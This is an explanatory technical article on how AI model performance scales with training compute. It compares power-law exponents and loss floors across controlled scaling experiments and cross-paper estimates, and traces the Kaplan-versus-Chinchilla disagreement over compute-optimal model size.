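# How AI performance grows with compute: controlled scaling experiments and cross-paper estimates compared

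## What a performance-versus-compute curve measures

In machine learning, a scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to a resource used in training, such as model size, the amount of training data or the amount of computation. Villalobos (2023), in *Scaling laws literature review*, dates the modern study of these laws to 2017, when Joel Hestness and colleagues found that test error in several domains fell along a regular curve as training data grew. Theorists had already expected regular curves, but usually steeper ones than the experiments found. Later work extended the laws to model size and then to computation.

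Computation, or compute, is a convenient measure of scale because it combines model size and data in one number and accounts for much of the cost of training. Researchers plot performance against compute in two ways. Some train one kind of model at many sizes and keep the rest of the method fixed. Others collect the results that different teams have published for different models and fit a line through them. Both groups report a slope, but whether the slopes are comparable depends on what the axes measure and which models are plotted.

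### The two axes

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its adjustable values are called parameters. For each token, making a prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as many operations. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter per token, or C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used this rule, and *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) found that it agreed with an itemized count to within about 10 percent. Chinchilla, the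 model built for the second paper, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

Many papers omit these figures, so compute has to be estimated more roughly by multiplying the number of processors by their speed and running time. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues) analyzed both kinds of count separately. If two ways of counting differ by a constant factor, switching between them shifts the curve left or right without changing its slope, but a factor that varies with model size changes the slope too.

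The vertical axis usually shows either a loss or an error rate. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. An average loss of 2.7 over a test text corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 15, and a loss of 2.2 to about 1 in 9. An error rate is the share of benchmark questions or images that a model gets wrong. The standard benchmark for image classifiers is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Loss changes whenever the model's confidence changes, but the error rate changes only when a top answer switches between wrong and right, so the two can fall at different rates even for the same model.

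Each point on the curve depends on a training recipe. The architecture specifies which operations the network performs and how they connect. Two architectures that recur in this field are the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward, and the Transformer, which relates all the tokens in a passage to one another directly. Hyperparameters are settings the experimenter chooses, such as the learning rate (how far each correction moves the parameters) and the batch size (how many examples go into each correction). *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses two dozen entries to specify one small Transformer, including the tokenizer and the ratio of tokens to parameters. A model family is a set of models of different sizes that share an architecture and a recipe. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (Zhai, Kolesnikov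 and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of Vision Transformers trained for image classification, with sizes from five million to nearly two billion parameters.

### Power laws and the price of halving the error

The simplest scaling law is a power law:

error = a · C^(−b)

The constant a sets the height of the curve. The exponent b sets how fast the error falls, and a larger b means faster improvement. Multiplying compute by some factor k always multiplies the error by k^(−b), whatever the starting point. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

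log(error) = log(a) − b · log(C)

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −b. This is why papers plot such data on log-log axes, where each step along an axis is a multiplication by ten. On ordinary axes the same curve plunges and then creeps along, and it is hard to judge by eye.

According to Villalobos, a typical curve has three parts: a flat start where the model does little better than guess, a middle stretch that follows a power law and so looks straight on log-log axes, and a plateau. Zhai and colleagues found that the straight stretch covered a little over two orders of magnitude of compute, with bends at both ends. A slope therefore describes only the range of compute it was fitted to, and extending it further assumes that the same power law still holds.

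The exponent b is easier to understand as the factor k by which compute must grow to halve the error. Setting k^(−b) = 1/2 gives k = 2^(1/b), so k rises quickly as b gets smaller.

| Exponent b | Error left after 10 times the compute | Compute needed to halve the error | Quantity that falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 89% | about 1,000,000 times | Whole loss of a language model, no floor (Kaplan and colleagues) |
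| 0.08 | 83% | about 5,800 times | ImageNet error rate across published models (Thompson and colleagues) |
| 0.154 | 70% | about 90 times | Language-model loss above a floor (from the fit of Hoffmann and colleagues) |
| 0.35 | 45% | about 7 times | A steep curve, for illustration |

These values do not yet conflict, because "the error" is a different quantity in each row that has a source. It can be a language model's loss, the number of mistakes on a set of photographs, or the loss that remains above a floor. Halving one of these is not equivalent to halving another, so ranking the exponents by size would mix up different quantities.

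The conversion is also very sensitive to b when b is small. Raising b from 0.05 to 0.06 reduces the compute needed for a halving from about a million times the starting amount to about 100,000 times, so a small uncertainty in b can change the estimate by a factor of ten.

### The floor under the curve

A pure power law heads toward zero error, which no real task allows. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their language-model losses without a floor and saw no bend at the upper end of their range, but they noted that the curve must flatten before it reaches zero. Text is partly unpredictable. After the words "my sister's name is", even a perfect model can only spread its probability over the plausible names. The usual remedy is to add a constant:

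L = E + a · C^(−b)

Here E is the irreducible loss, or floor, and only the excess L − E follows the power law.

Hoffmann and colleagues started from a version with separate terms for model size (N) and training data (D), L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. The second term is the loss added by limited model size, and the third is the loss added by limited training data. Their fit gave E = 1.69, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Since C ≈ 6ND, the same compute can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot, and the compute-optimal choice is the split with the lowest loss. With that split, both terms shrink at the same rate as compute grows, with exponent αβ/(α + β), or 0.154, which gives the third row of the table. Halving the distance to 1.69, for instance from a loss of 2.69 to one of 2.19, therefore takes about 90 times the compute.

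Leaving the floor out of a fit can change the exponent a great deal. In the invented curve L = 1.7 + (C/C₀)^(−0.15), C₀ is the smallest budget tested and 1.7 is the floor. At C₀ the loss is 2.70. At 100 times C₀ the excess over the floor has dropped from 1 to about 0.50, so the loss is 2.20. A straight line through these two losses on log-log axes, with no floor, gives an exponent of log(2.70/2.20)/log(100), or about 0.044, instead of the true 0.15. With the true exponent, halving the excess takes about 100 times as much compute. The fitted exponent implies that several million times as much compute would halve the whole loss, which is impossible here because half of 2.70 is 1.35, below the floor.

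At any point on the curve, the slope of the total loss on log-log axes equals b · (L − E)/L, which is the true exponent times the share of the loss above the floor. In the example, that share is 37 percent at the start and 23 percent after the hundredfold increase, so the apparent slope falls from 0.056 to 0.034 even though the true exponent stays the same. Extrapolating without a floor also gives wrong predictions. After two further hundredfold increases, the true curve is at 1.83, but the line without a floor predicts 1.46, which is impossible because it is below the floor.

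The floor, E, can't be observed directly. Researchers infer it from how the curve bends, and the bend is faint when the data are noisy or lie far above the floor. Gundlach and colleagues used 1.9 and listed published estimates for web text from 1.68 to 2.01. Their exponents barely depended on the exact value within a reasonable range. This makes sense for small models, because most of their loss is excess above the floor. A Transformer trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP in their setup had a loss near 5.3. The choice of floor matters more when the loss is closer to it. In the invented example, assuming a floor of 1.5 instead of 1.7 would lower the fitted exponent from 0.15 to about 0.12. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used published results, mostly left the floor out because it was hard to estimate well from those data.

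Error rates can have floors as well. Zhai and colleagues added a constant to their ImageNet curves because their largest models' error rates did not seem to be approaching zero. They interpreted this constant as a sign of a performance ceiling on the benchmark, rather than as the randomness of the data, which is how one can interpret the constant in a language model's loss.

### Two ways to collect the points

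In a controlled scaling experiment, one team trains one architecture at several sizes and holds the data source, code and tuning rules fixed. Hoffmann and colleagues, for example, trained over 400 language models with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters. In one part of the study, they trained models of various sizes at each of nine compute budgets. Plotted against model size, the losses for one budget form a U-shaped curve, whose lowest point is the best result the recipe can achieve with that much compute. The best results at successive budgets trace the compute-optimal frontier, whose slope is the scaling exponent. Such an experiment shows a developer what happens when they scale that model. The result holds for that recipe and range of sizes, and Zhai and colleagues warned that their conclusions might not carry over to other scales or model families.

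A cross-paper estimate uses existing models instead of training a new series. Researchers search the literature for models that different teams tested on the same benchmark, work out how much compute each one used, and regress performance on compute. Thompson and colleagues did this for several benchmarks, and stated that they wanted to know how the field as a whole scales as well as how particular models do. The architecture, data and tuning may all change along with the compute between models. This is partly deliberate, because a record of the field ought to include its inventions. The slope measures how the field's performance has changed with the compute it used, but does not by itself give the effect of adding compute to any one model in the sample.

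### Algorithmic progress and compute-equivalent gain

Comparing the two designs requires a measure of how much better a method has become, because new methods appear between one published model and the next. The usual measure is compute. Ho and colleagues call one algorithm twice as good as another if it reaches the same benchmark result with half the compute. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given performance. The name is slightly misleading because both better training data and better architectures reduce the compute needed. For this reason, an essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, prefers the term "software progress."

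For a single improvement the corresponding number is the compute-equivalent gain. The term comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, who wanted to compare techniques that developers apply to a model after its main training, such as teaching it to use a web browser. Ten percent more accuracy on a mathematics test and ten percent more on a knowledge test are not the same achievement, so they converted both into compute. The steps are:

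1. Train a model with compute C by the old method and measure its performance.
2. Measure the performance at the same compute C with the improvement added.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to match the improved result.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If the old method would need five times the compute to match the new one, the gain is 5. Step 3 uses the old method's scaling curve, so the gain depends on that curve's exponent, b. For example, a new method that lowers the error by 5 percent has a gain of about 1.4 if b = 0.154 and about 2.8 if b = 0.05. Davidson and colleagues therefore note that a gain is relative to a model family.

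On log-log axes, an improvement that lowers a without changing b shifts the line left, parallel to the old one, so the gain is the same at every compute budget. If the new line is steeper, the gap between the lines, and therefore the gain, grows with compute. A single number can't describe such a scale-dependent improvement, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain as a function of compute and use "multiplier" only for its value at a chosen budget.

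The choice of budget affects the measured gain even in a simple case. Suppose an old method has an exponent of 0.10 and a new one 0.12, with no floor, and the two perform equally well at some small budget. To match a model trained by the new method with a thousand times that budget, the old method would need about four times as much compute, a gain of 4 by Davidson and colleagues' definition. Gundlach and colleagues instead start from a model trained by the old method. If that model has the thousandfold budget, the new method matches it with a little under a third of the compute, a gain of 3.2.

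## What experiments on one architecture find

*Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), the oldest of the main controlled studies, increased the amount of training data, and compute rose as a result. It trained network designs from four fields (machine translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition), each on larger and larger portions of a single dataset. The experiments used about 50 years of processor time.

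The team shuffled each training set and cut it into portions, each roughly twice as large as the last, spanning two to three orders of magnitude. For each portion they searched for the model size with the lowest error on the same held-out examples, and in most cases they also searched over learning rates and batch sizes. They kept the architecture and data source the same throughout.

In all four fields, error fell as a power law of the number of training examples. The exponent was about 0.07 for predicting the next word, 0.09 for the next character, 0.13 for translation, 0.30 for speech and 0.31 for the ImageNet error rate. Most theory had predicted 0.5 or 1. The ImageNet exponent rose from 0.31 to 0.49 for the same models when an answer counted as right if the correct category was among the classifier's five best guesses.

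Hestness and colleagues also claimed that better models shift the curve without changing its slope. For word prediction they compared LSTMs of two depths with another recurrent design, and the exponents agreed to within about 1 percent although the errors differed. Two speech recognizers with quite different internals shared an exponent of 0.30. Switching the character models to Adam, a newer rule for updating a model's weights, cut the loss by about 5 percent and left the slope almost unchanged. At that slope, training on about 1.7 times as much data would give the same cut, and if the slopes really are equal, that multiple holds at any scale.

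A few comparisons are limited evidence for such a broad claim. None of the designs was a Transformer, and the team wrote only that they had not yet found anything that changed the exponent. Later comparisons of LSTMs with Transformers were a harder test of the claim.

The exponents also differ from compute exponents, because larger datasets need larger models, so compute grows faster than data. In the word-prediction experiments, the best model size grew roughly as the 0.69 power of dataset size. If the number of passes over the data stayed constant, compute grew roughly as the 1.69 power of dataset size, and the exponent against compute would be about 0.04 instead of 0.066.

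### From training runs to a compute curve

A compute curve needs one more search than a data curve, to find the best split of each budget between model size and data. Hoffmann and colleagues handled this in three ways. The most direct of them goes as follows:

1. Train a grid of model sizes, each for several lengths of time. They used sizes from 70 million to 10 billion parameters and four lengths per size, the longest 16 times the shortest.
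2. Smooth each run's loss and plot it against the compute spent so far, which gives one falling curve per run.
3. At each of many compute values, pick the run with the lowest loss. They did this at 1,500 values. The chosen points form the lower edge of the whole bundle of curves.
4. Fit a formula to the lower edge, with or without a floor.

The lower edge is usually shallower than the curves above it. Hestness and colleagues saw the same effect when they varied the amount of data. Two translation models of fixed size improved with exponents of 0.36 and 0.30 before leveling off, while the best model at each data size followed a longer, flatter line with an exponent of 0.13.

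The grid of model sizes can be fairly coarse. According to Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted formula, a budget of 10²¹ FLOP gives a loss of 2.49 with 200 million parameters, 2.33 with 2 billion and 2.50 with 20 billion. Halving or doubling the 2-billion-parameter size raises the loss by less than 0.02. A modest mistake in model size does little harm unless it grows with scale and changes the slope of the whole edge.

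The learning rate normally falls during a run on a preset schedule, and the loss improves as it falls. Halfway through a long run, the loss is therefore higher than it would be at the end of a run planned to stop there. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a schedule more than 25 percent too long noticeably hurt the result, so they trained separate runs for each length. Zhai and colleagues found a method that needs less compute. They kept the learning rate fairly high for most of training, then lowered it in a short "cooldown" that they could start at several points in the same run.

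Fitting also involves judgment, and defensible choices can change the slope. Kaplan and colleagues left single-layer networks out of their power-law fits because the data had a visible lump at the transition from one layer to two. Hoffmann and colleagues used a fitting method that gives outliers less weight, and it treated many of the low-compute runs as outliers. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) required the fitted curve to lie below the best runs.

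### Language-model loss

Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. The smallest model had 768 parameters and the largest had 1.5 billion, not counting those that store the vocabulary. They also varied the shape of the network, which had little effect on the loss at a given size. A model with six very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of a 48-layer model.

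Most of these runs used one batch size, which wastes compute early in training, when smaller batches would make nearly as much progress per step. To correct for this, the team estimated how much compute each run would have needed with very small batches:

C_min = C / (1 + B/B_crit)

B is the batch size, and B_crit is the size above which larger batches bring diminishing returns. The exponent of 0.050 describes how loss changes with this adjusted compute over eight orders of magnitude. It is close to the 0.052 that the paper's theory predicts from separately fitted exponents for model size (0.076), training steps (0.76) and batch size (0.21). The theory adds the reciprocals of these three exponents, 1/0.076 + 1/0.76 + 1/0.21, to get about 19.2, and the compute exponent is the reciprocal of that sum.

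Hoffmann and colleagues worked with larger models, most of them above 500 million parameters. They estimated the best model size for a given amount of compute by tracing the lower edge, by finding the best size at each of nine fixed budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and by deriving it from the three-term formula. The three methods gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so the best model size grows roughly as the square root of compute. This conflicts with the exponent of 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues found. Repeating the fixed-budget experiment gave 0.50 on a different collection of web text and 0.53 on computer code.

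Their exponent for the loss itself, 0.154, is less reliable because any error in the three-term formula it is derived from would affect it. The bootstrap interval for the best-size exponent was 0.454 to 0.455 with that formula and 0.462 to 0.534 with the fixed budgets. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that partly reconstructed the original data, disputes the reported confidence intervals.

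The lower edge also curved slightly. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted straight lines to the first, middle and last thirds of the points and got different projections, so an exponent fitted only to small models would have given them wrong projections for large ones. They left the curvature out of their main analysis.

### Images, video and mathematics

Henighan and colleagues tested whether the regularity held beyond text. They trained the same basic Transformer to predict, piece by piece, web images at several resolutions, short videos, image-caption pairs, and the answers to computer-generated mathematics problems. They kept the setup much the same throughout, apart from adjustments such as deeper, narrower networks for images and mathematics.

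The loss in every domain, after subtracting a floor, followed a power law in compute. The exponent was 0.19 for images of 8 by 8 pixels, 0.16 for 16 by 16 and 0.10 for 32 by 32. It was 0.14 for video and 0.17 for mathematics. The image results are the most informative because only the resolution of the pictures changed, not their content or the architecture. The exponent fell by almost half between the lowest and highest resolutions, so it evidently depends on the data as well as on the network.

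One possible explanation comes from two theoretical analyses that Villalobos singles out, in which the exponent is inversely proportional to the intrinsic dimension of the data, roughly the number of independent ways in which examples can differ. Larger images can differ in more ways, so they would have a smaller exponent. But the theory is far from settled, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) says it is still unclear why language-model loss follows a power law at all.

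For the smallest images, nearly all the loss was the floor, the part that more compute cannot remove. In the fitted law, the floor is 3.13 and the excess above it is about 0.03 at one petaflop-day of compute (8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations). A hundred times more compute would cut the excess by more than half but the total loss by less than 1 percent, so someone who looked only at the total would conclude that scaling had stopped.

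Henighan and colleagues further trained their 32-by-32 image models to classify ImageNet pictures. Classification kept improving with model size along a power law, even at sizes where the loss on generating images had begun to flatten. The small excess loss that remains can evidently still contain information that matters for another task.

The team left two kinds of unusually hard probability problem out of the mathematics trend because they would have dominated it. On these problems, larger models had a worse loss than some smaller ones, although they got more answers right.

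For language, Henighan and colleagues reported a power law with an exponent of 0.048 for OpenAI's GPT-3 family, whose largest model has 175 billion parameters. The fit includes no floor, because one could not be estimated meaningfully even from models that large. The gap between 0.048 for text and 0.10 to 0.19 for other kinds of data therefore reflects differences in both the data and the fitting method.

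### ImageNet error rates

The experiment by Zhai and colleagues is the most comparable to the cross-paper estimates because it measures the error rate on ImageNet. Most of their training images came from a private Google collection of nearly three billion pictures with noisy, partly automatic labels. They varied model size, length of training and the number of images, which ranged from 30 million to 3 billion. Compute ranged from less than one to more than 10,000 TPUv3 core-days, where a core-day is one day of computation on one core of a Google AI chip.

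They then measured ImageNet error in two ways. For fine-tuning, they continued training the whole network on ImageNet's photographs. For the 10-shot test, they froze the network and trained only a simple classifier on top of it, using ten labeled photographs per category. Before training, they had removed near-duplicates of the test images from the private collection.

The best results at each budget followed what they called a double-saturating power law:

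E = c + a · (C + d)^(−b)

E is the error rate and c is the floor. The small constant d flattens the curve at the lower end, since a model trained with almost no compute can still guess. Zhai and colleagues fitted these values, with C in core-days:

- fine-tuning: E = 0.09 + 0.26 · (C + 0.01)^(−0.35)
- 10-shot: E = 0.12 + 0.63 · (C + 0.52)^(−0.32)

The exponent of 0.35 is much larger than those for language, but it applies only to the part of the error above 9 percent, which soon becomes small. The next table shows the error rate under the fine-tuning law at five budgets. The last column gives the slope of the whole error rate on log-log axes.

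| Compute (core-days) | Error rate | Part above the floor | Slope of the whole error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.9% | 25.9 points | 0.26 |
| 10 | 20.6% | 11.6 points | 0.20 |
| 100 | 14.2% | 5.2 points | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 11.3% | 2.3 points | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 10.0% | 1.0 point | 0.04 |

So the same experiment yields an exponent of 0.35 with the floor subtracted and a slope anywhere from 0.26 to 0.04 without it, depending on the part of the curve. The exponent with the floor subtracted is also very sensitive to the assumed floor, because the best model's error of 9.55 percent was close to the assumed 9 percent. If the floor were 8 percent instead, the exponent between 10 and 10,000 core-days would be about 0.26.

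Model size and data had to grow together to stay on the curve. A model with 303 million parameters, trained on 30 million images, reached 72.2 percent accuracy in the 10-shot test after 400,000 steps, then fell to 67.2 percent after 4 million steps. With 3 billion images, it reached 81.5 percent. A model with 5.5 million parameters gained almost nothing from the extra images (51.6 percent against 52.1 percent) because it was too small to use them.

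The team repeated the 10-shot experiment on a public dataset, ImageNet-21k, with between 1 million and 13 million images. The same form of law fit the results, but with an exponent of 0.61 and an error floor of 24 percent. At 100 core-days, that law gives an error of about 30 percent, compared with about 26 percent for the private collection. Training on the public dataset gives a higher error, despite the much larger exponent, because the floor is high.

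Core-days measure hardware time, not operations, so the slope in FLOP would be different if large models use the chips more or less efficiently than small ones. The law also fitted some other image collections less well. For one of them, a set of pet photographs, Zhai and colleagues conceded that their models might not be ideal or that the law might not be universal.

### The exponents side by side

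| Study | Error measure and what grows | Range | Exponent | Floor subtracted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues | Word-prediction loss, data | 0.1% to 40% of a billion-word collection | 0.066 | No |
| Hestness and colleagues | Translation error rate per token, data | Up to 4.5 million sentence pairs | 0.128 | No |
| Hestness and colleagues | Speech error rate per character, data | Up to 11,940 hours of speech | 0.299 | No |
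| Hestness and colleagues | ImageNet error rate, data | About 25 to 800 images per category | 0.309 | No |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Language-model loss, compute | Eight orders of magnitude | 0.050 | No |
| Henighan and colleagues | Language-model loss, compute | GPT-3 family, up to 175 billion parameters | 0.048 | No |
| Henighan and colleagues | Loss on images, video and mathematics, compute | Up to roughly a billion parameters | 0.10 to 0.19 | Yes |
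| Hoffmann and colleagues | Language-model loss, compute | 70 million to 16 billion parameters | 0.154 (from the fitted formula) | Yes, 1.69 |
| Zhai and colleagues | ImageNet error after fine-tuning, compute | Under 1 to over 10,000 core-days | 0.35 | Yes, 9% |
| Zhai and colleagues | ImageNet 10-shot error, compute | Under 1 to over 10,000 core-days | 0.32 | Yes, 12% |
| Zhai and colleagues | ImageNet 10-shot error, compute, public data | 1 million to 13 million images | 0.61 | Yes, 24% |

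For language-model loss against compute, the two exponents fitted without a floor are about 0.05, and the one fitted with a floor is three times as large. Much of that gap is expected, because the fit with a floor subtracts 1.69 from losses of 2 or 3. Image error rates fall faster than language-model loss under either convention, except near the floor. The table does not support a single exponent for all neural networks, or even for all Transformers.

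### Forecasting runs that had not happened yet

A good fit to existing points is weak evidence, because a flexible formula can follow almost any smooth curve. Predicting a run well outside the fitted range is a harder test, and GPT-3 allows a rough version of it. Its largest model had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. That took about 3,600 petaflop-days, some 270 times the compute of the largest standard run Kaplan and colleagues describe. Their law predicts a loss of 1.76 at that compute, and the line Henighan and colleagues report for the GPT-3 family gives 1.73. The closeness is partly luck, because the two families did not train on identical text, but a pure power law did hold over a long extrapolation.

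Hoffmann and colleagues' methods implied that Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model, was much too large for its compute budget, and that the best size was between 40 billion and 70 billion parameters. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model at the upper end of that range, with the same compute and over four times as much text. The three-term formula predicts a loss of about 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher. Chinchilla did better on nearly every evaluation. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6 percent, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher.

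This was a real prediction, but it concerned how to divide a compute budget and provided little evidence about the slope. The two models also differed in more than size, because Chinchilla used a newer optimizer, which by itself improves the loss, and a slightly different tokenizer. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that they had only two comparable runs at that scale and none at intermediate scales.

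The longest extrapolation of this kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI trained smaller models by the same method as GPT-4, each with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and fitted a power law with a floor to their losses on internal code that was not in the training data. It forecast GPT-4's final loss from this curve shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run, and the actual loss was very close to the forecast.

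The forecast shows that a developer who keeps the recipe fixed can predict loss across four orders of magnitude of compute. It is a weaker test of the exponent than it seems. If the fitted exponent is off by 0.01, the predicted excess above the floor is off by about 10 percent after a ten-thousandfold extrapolation. When that excess is a tenth of the total loss, the total is off by only 1 percent. OpenAI published neither the exponent nor the amount of compute, so outsiders can't compare its exponent with the others.

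Ability is harder to forecast. The same report describes a successful prediction of GPT-4's pass rate on part of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. But it also notes that performance on a single problem may occasionally get worse with scale, and that some abilities remain hard to predict. Villalobos cites a 2022 study by Ethan Caballero and colleagues, which found that it is hard to tell from small-scale data where a scaling curve will break.

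### Open model suites and larger scales

Much of this early evidence came from companies that kept their models or data private, but more recent experiments are easier to check. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studies models that produce text by removing noise from a whole passage instead of writing from left to right. Its release includes the training and scaling-law fitting code, the finished models and intermediate checkpoints (copies saved during training). *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) provides open baseline models for reproducible comparisons of models and datasets.

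*Meta-Scaling Laws* (2026) returns to a broad range of tasks, measuring scaling in next-word prediction, translation, image classification, speech recognition and the classification of hospital records. The range is similar to that of Hestness and colleagues, with medicine added. Some of the datasets are small by current standards, such as 100 million tokens of Wikipedia and 1,000 hours of speech, so a study like this can test whether the regularity is general but is less useful for testing whether it holds at very large scale.

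Outsiders can plot their own scaling curves from open model families that come in several sizes. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses checkpoints from OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters and from Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion. It also uses two 7-billion-parameter models from the LLM360 project that were trained on very different mixtures of code and ordinary text.

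These suites are more useful for studying how a model develops than for measuring a compute exponent. Three model sizes spanning a factor of 13 or 30 give a poor estimate of the slope. The checkpoints can't simply serve as extra data points because, as Hoffmann and colleagues noted, a model saved partway through a conventional learning-rate schedule has a higher loss than one trained to finish at that point.

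For images, the largest increase in scale came from *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, which trained a model more than ten times the size of the largest one from Zhai and colleagues. With its network frozen, the model reached 89.5 percent accuracy on ImageNet, an error rate of 10.5 percent. The earlier model's error rate was 9.55 percent, but it was fine-tuned, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Even so, the tenfold increase in size did not greatly reduce error, as expected on a benchmark where error is already near its floor.

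Loss keeps falling smoothly when a developer scales up one training recipe, and the GPT-4 forecast is strong evidence that this remains true far beyond the runs used for the fit. But the evidence doesn't support a constant exponent for the whole loss. Hoffmann and colleagues saw curvature in the trend for language models, and for image models the curve flattens toward its floor within the range that Zhai and colleagues tested.

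### What a fixed recipe leaves out

A controlled experiment holds the method fixed, which makes its results clear but limits what they can forecast. Before scaling up, Zhai and colleagues improved their training recipe in trials on a mid-sized model. They found that a much stronger penalty on large values in the final layer made the network better at learning from a few examples, although it did worse on its original training task. They could not fully explain this. If they had measured their scaling curve before this discovery, it would have described a worse model, and its shape would not have shown that the improvement was possible.

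New methods may also change the form of the law. Villalobos describes work by Ben Sorscher and colleagues (2022) showing that, for some tasks, pruning the training data can make loss fall exponentially with dataset size instead of as a power law. Hestness and colleagues had suggested data filtering as one possible way to improve on the power law, but they drew their portions of the data at random, and their experiments could not show whether filtering would help, or by how much.

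"Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically" reported scaling curves for recurrent language models in December 2017, six months after the Transformer was introduced. More runs with LSTMs would have made the LSTM exponent more precise, but they would not have shown how the Transformer would scale.

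## Why controlled experiments disagree with each other

Models within one study are comparable because they share a fixed recipe, but different teams can fix different recipes. The best-known conflict of this kind is over how to divide a larger compute budget between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as compute raised to the power 0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues found an exponent of 0.50. The amount of data grows with the remaining exponent, 0.27 or 0.50. With a hundred times the compute, a developer following Kaplan's rule would build a model 29 times larger and train it on 3.5 times as much text. Under Hoffmann's rule, both would grow tenfold.

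### Tracing the conflict to its causes

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian et al., 2024) reproduced Kaplan's result, then changed the method step by step until the result matched Hoffmann's. The study analyzed more than 900 training runs, covering 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters and two web text datasets, OpenWebText2 and RefinedWeb. The table gives the exponent relating the best model size to compute after each step. Each row keeps the changes above it, except that the last row returns to a constant learning rate.

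| Step | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's settings | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Count the compute of the final layer | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The starting values are above 0.73 because Kaplan's exponent was 0.88 before an adjustment for batch size lowered it to 0.73. When Porian and colleagues tuned the batch size but kept Kaplan's other two errors, in counting and warmup, they got 0.717.

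The counting error is that Kaplan and colleagues left two parts of the model out of its size, and therefore out of the compute. One is the embedding, an input table that turns each token into a list of numbers. The other is the head, a final layer that computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. Looking up a token takes almost no arithmetic, but the head requires a full matrix multiplication. For Porian and colleagues' smallest model, Kaplan's method counts 0.33 million parameters instead of 5.17 million, an undercount of 94 percent. For their largest, the undercount is only 8 percent. The models therefore seem to span a 2,500-fold range of sizes when the true range is 174-fold, which changes the slope.

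The same cause emerged from a mostly mathematical analysis by Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*. From Hoffmann's list of models, they estimated how total size depends on the number N of parameters outside the embedding:

total parameters ≈ N + 47,491 · N^(1/3)

By this formula, the embedding accounts for half of all parameters when N is about 10 million, but only 3.5 percent when N is 1.5 billion. Pearce and Song put the relation into Hoffmann's loss formula, simulated 20 models over Kaplan's range of sizes, and measured everything without the embedding. Hoffmann's formula itself implies an exponent of 0.46 or 0.51, depending on which published constants they used, but the simulated data gave 0.74 or 0.78. They then trained five models with 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when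 they left out the embedding.

Warmup is the phase at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan's warmup lasted about 1.57 billion tokens for every model. At small compute budgets, the best runs ended before or soon after warmup finished, so small models needed extra text to get past it. This inflated the best amount of data at those budgets and made it appear to grow more slowly with compute. Porian and colleagues gave each model as many warmup tokens as it had parameters, which lowered the exponent for the best model size by about 0.10.

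Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected that learning-rate decay explained the disagreement with Kaplan. Kaplan's schedule spread the decay over 131 billion tokens, but the best runs at Porian's budgets used at most 10 billion, so the learning rate barely fell. Giving every run a complete decay moved the exponent by only 0.03, and the setup in the last row of the table gives an exponent close to 0.50 with no decay. Pearce and Song likewise got 0.49 both without decay and with a separate decay for each of six training lengths. Decay lowers the loss, especially at larger budgets, but has little effect on the best split between model size and data.

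The remaining cause was tuning. Kaplan's batches of about 524,000 tokens were so large that the best run for a small model lasted only a few hundred steps. Porian and colleagues used 642 further runs to find better settings. Their tuned batches grow from about 41,000 tokens for the smallest model to 1.3 million for the largest, while the learning rate falls from 0.013 to 0.0024. The resulting scaling law predicts a model size within 15 percent of Chinchilla's at the same compute budget.

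The two explanations differ on how much the counting error matters. Pearce and Song attribute most of the conflict to it, while on RefinedWeb it accounts for 0.13 of the total drop of 0.34 in Porian's exponent. Pearce and Song set out to explain a different starting figure, the adjusted 0.73, and did not examine the warmup. The effects also interact, so correcting them in another order would probably change how much of the drop each one accounts for. Porian's breakdown has stronger experimental support because it comes from real runs with about a thousand times as much compute.

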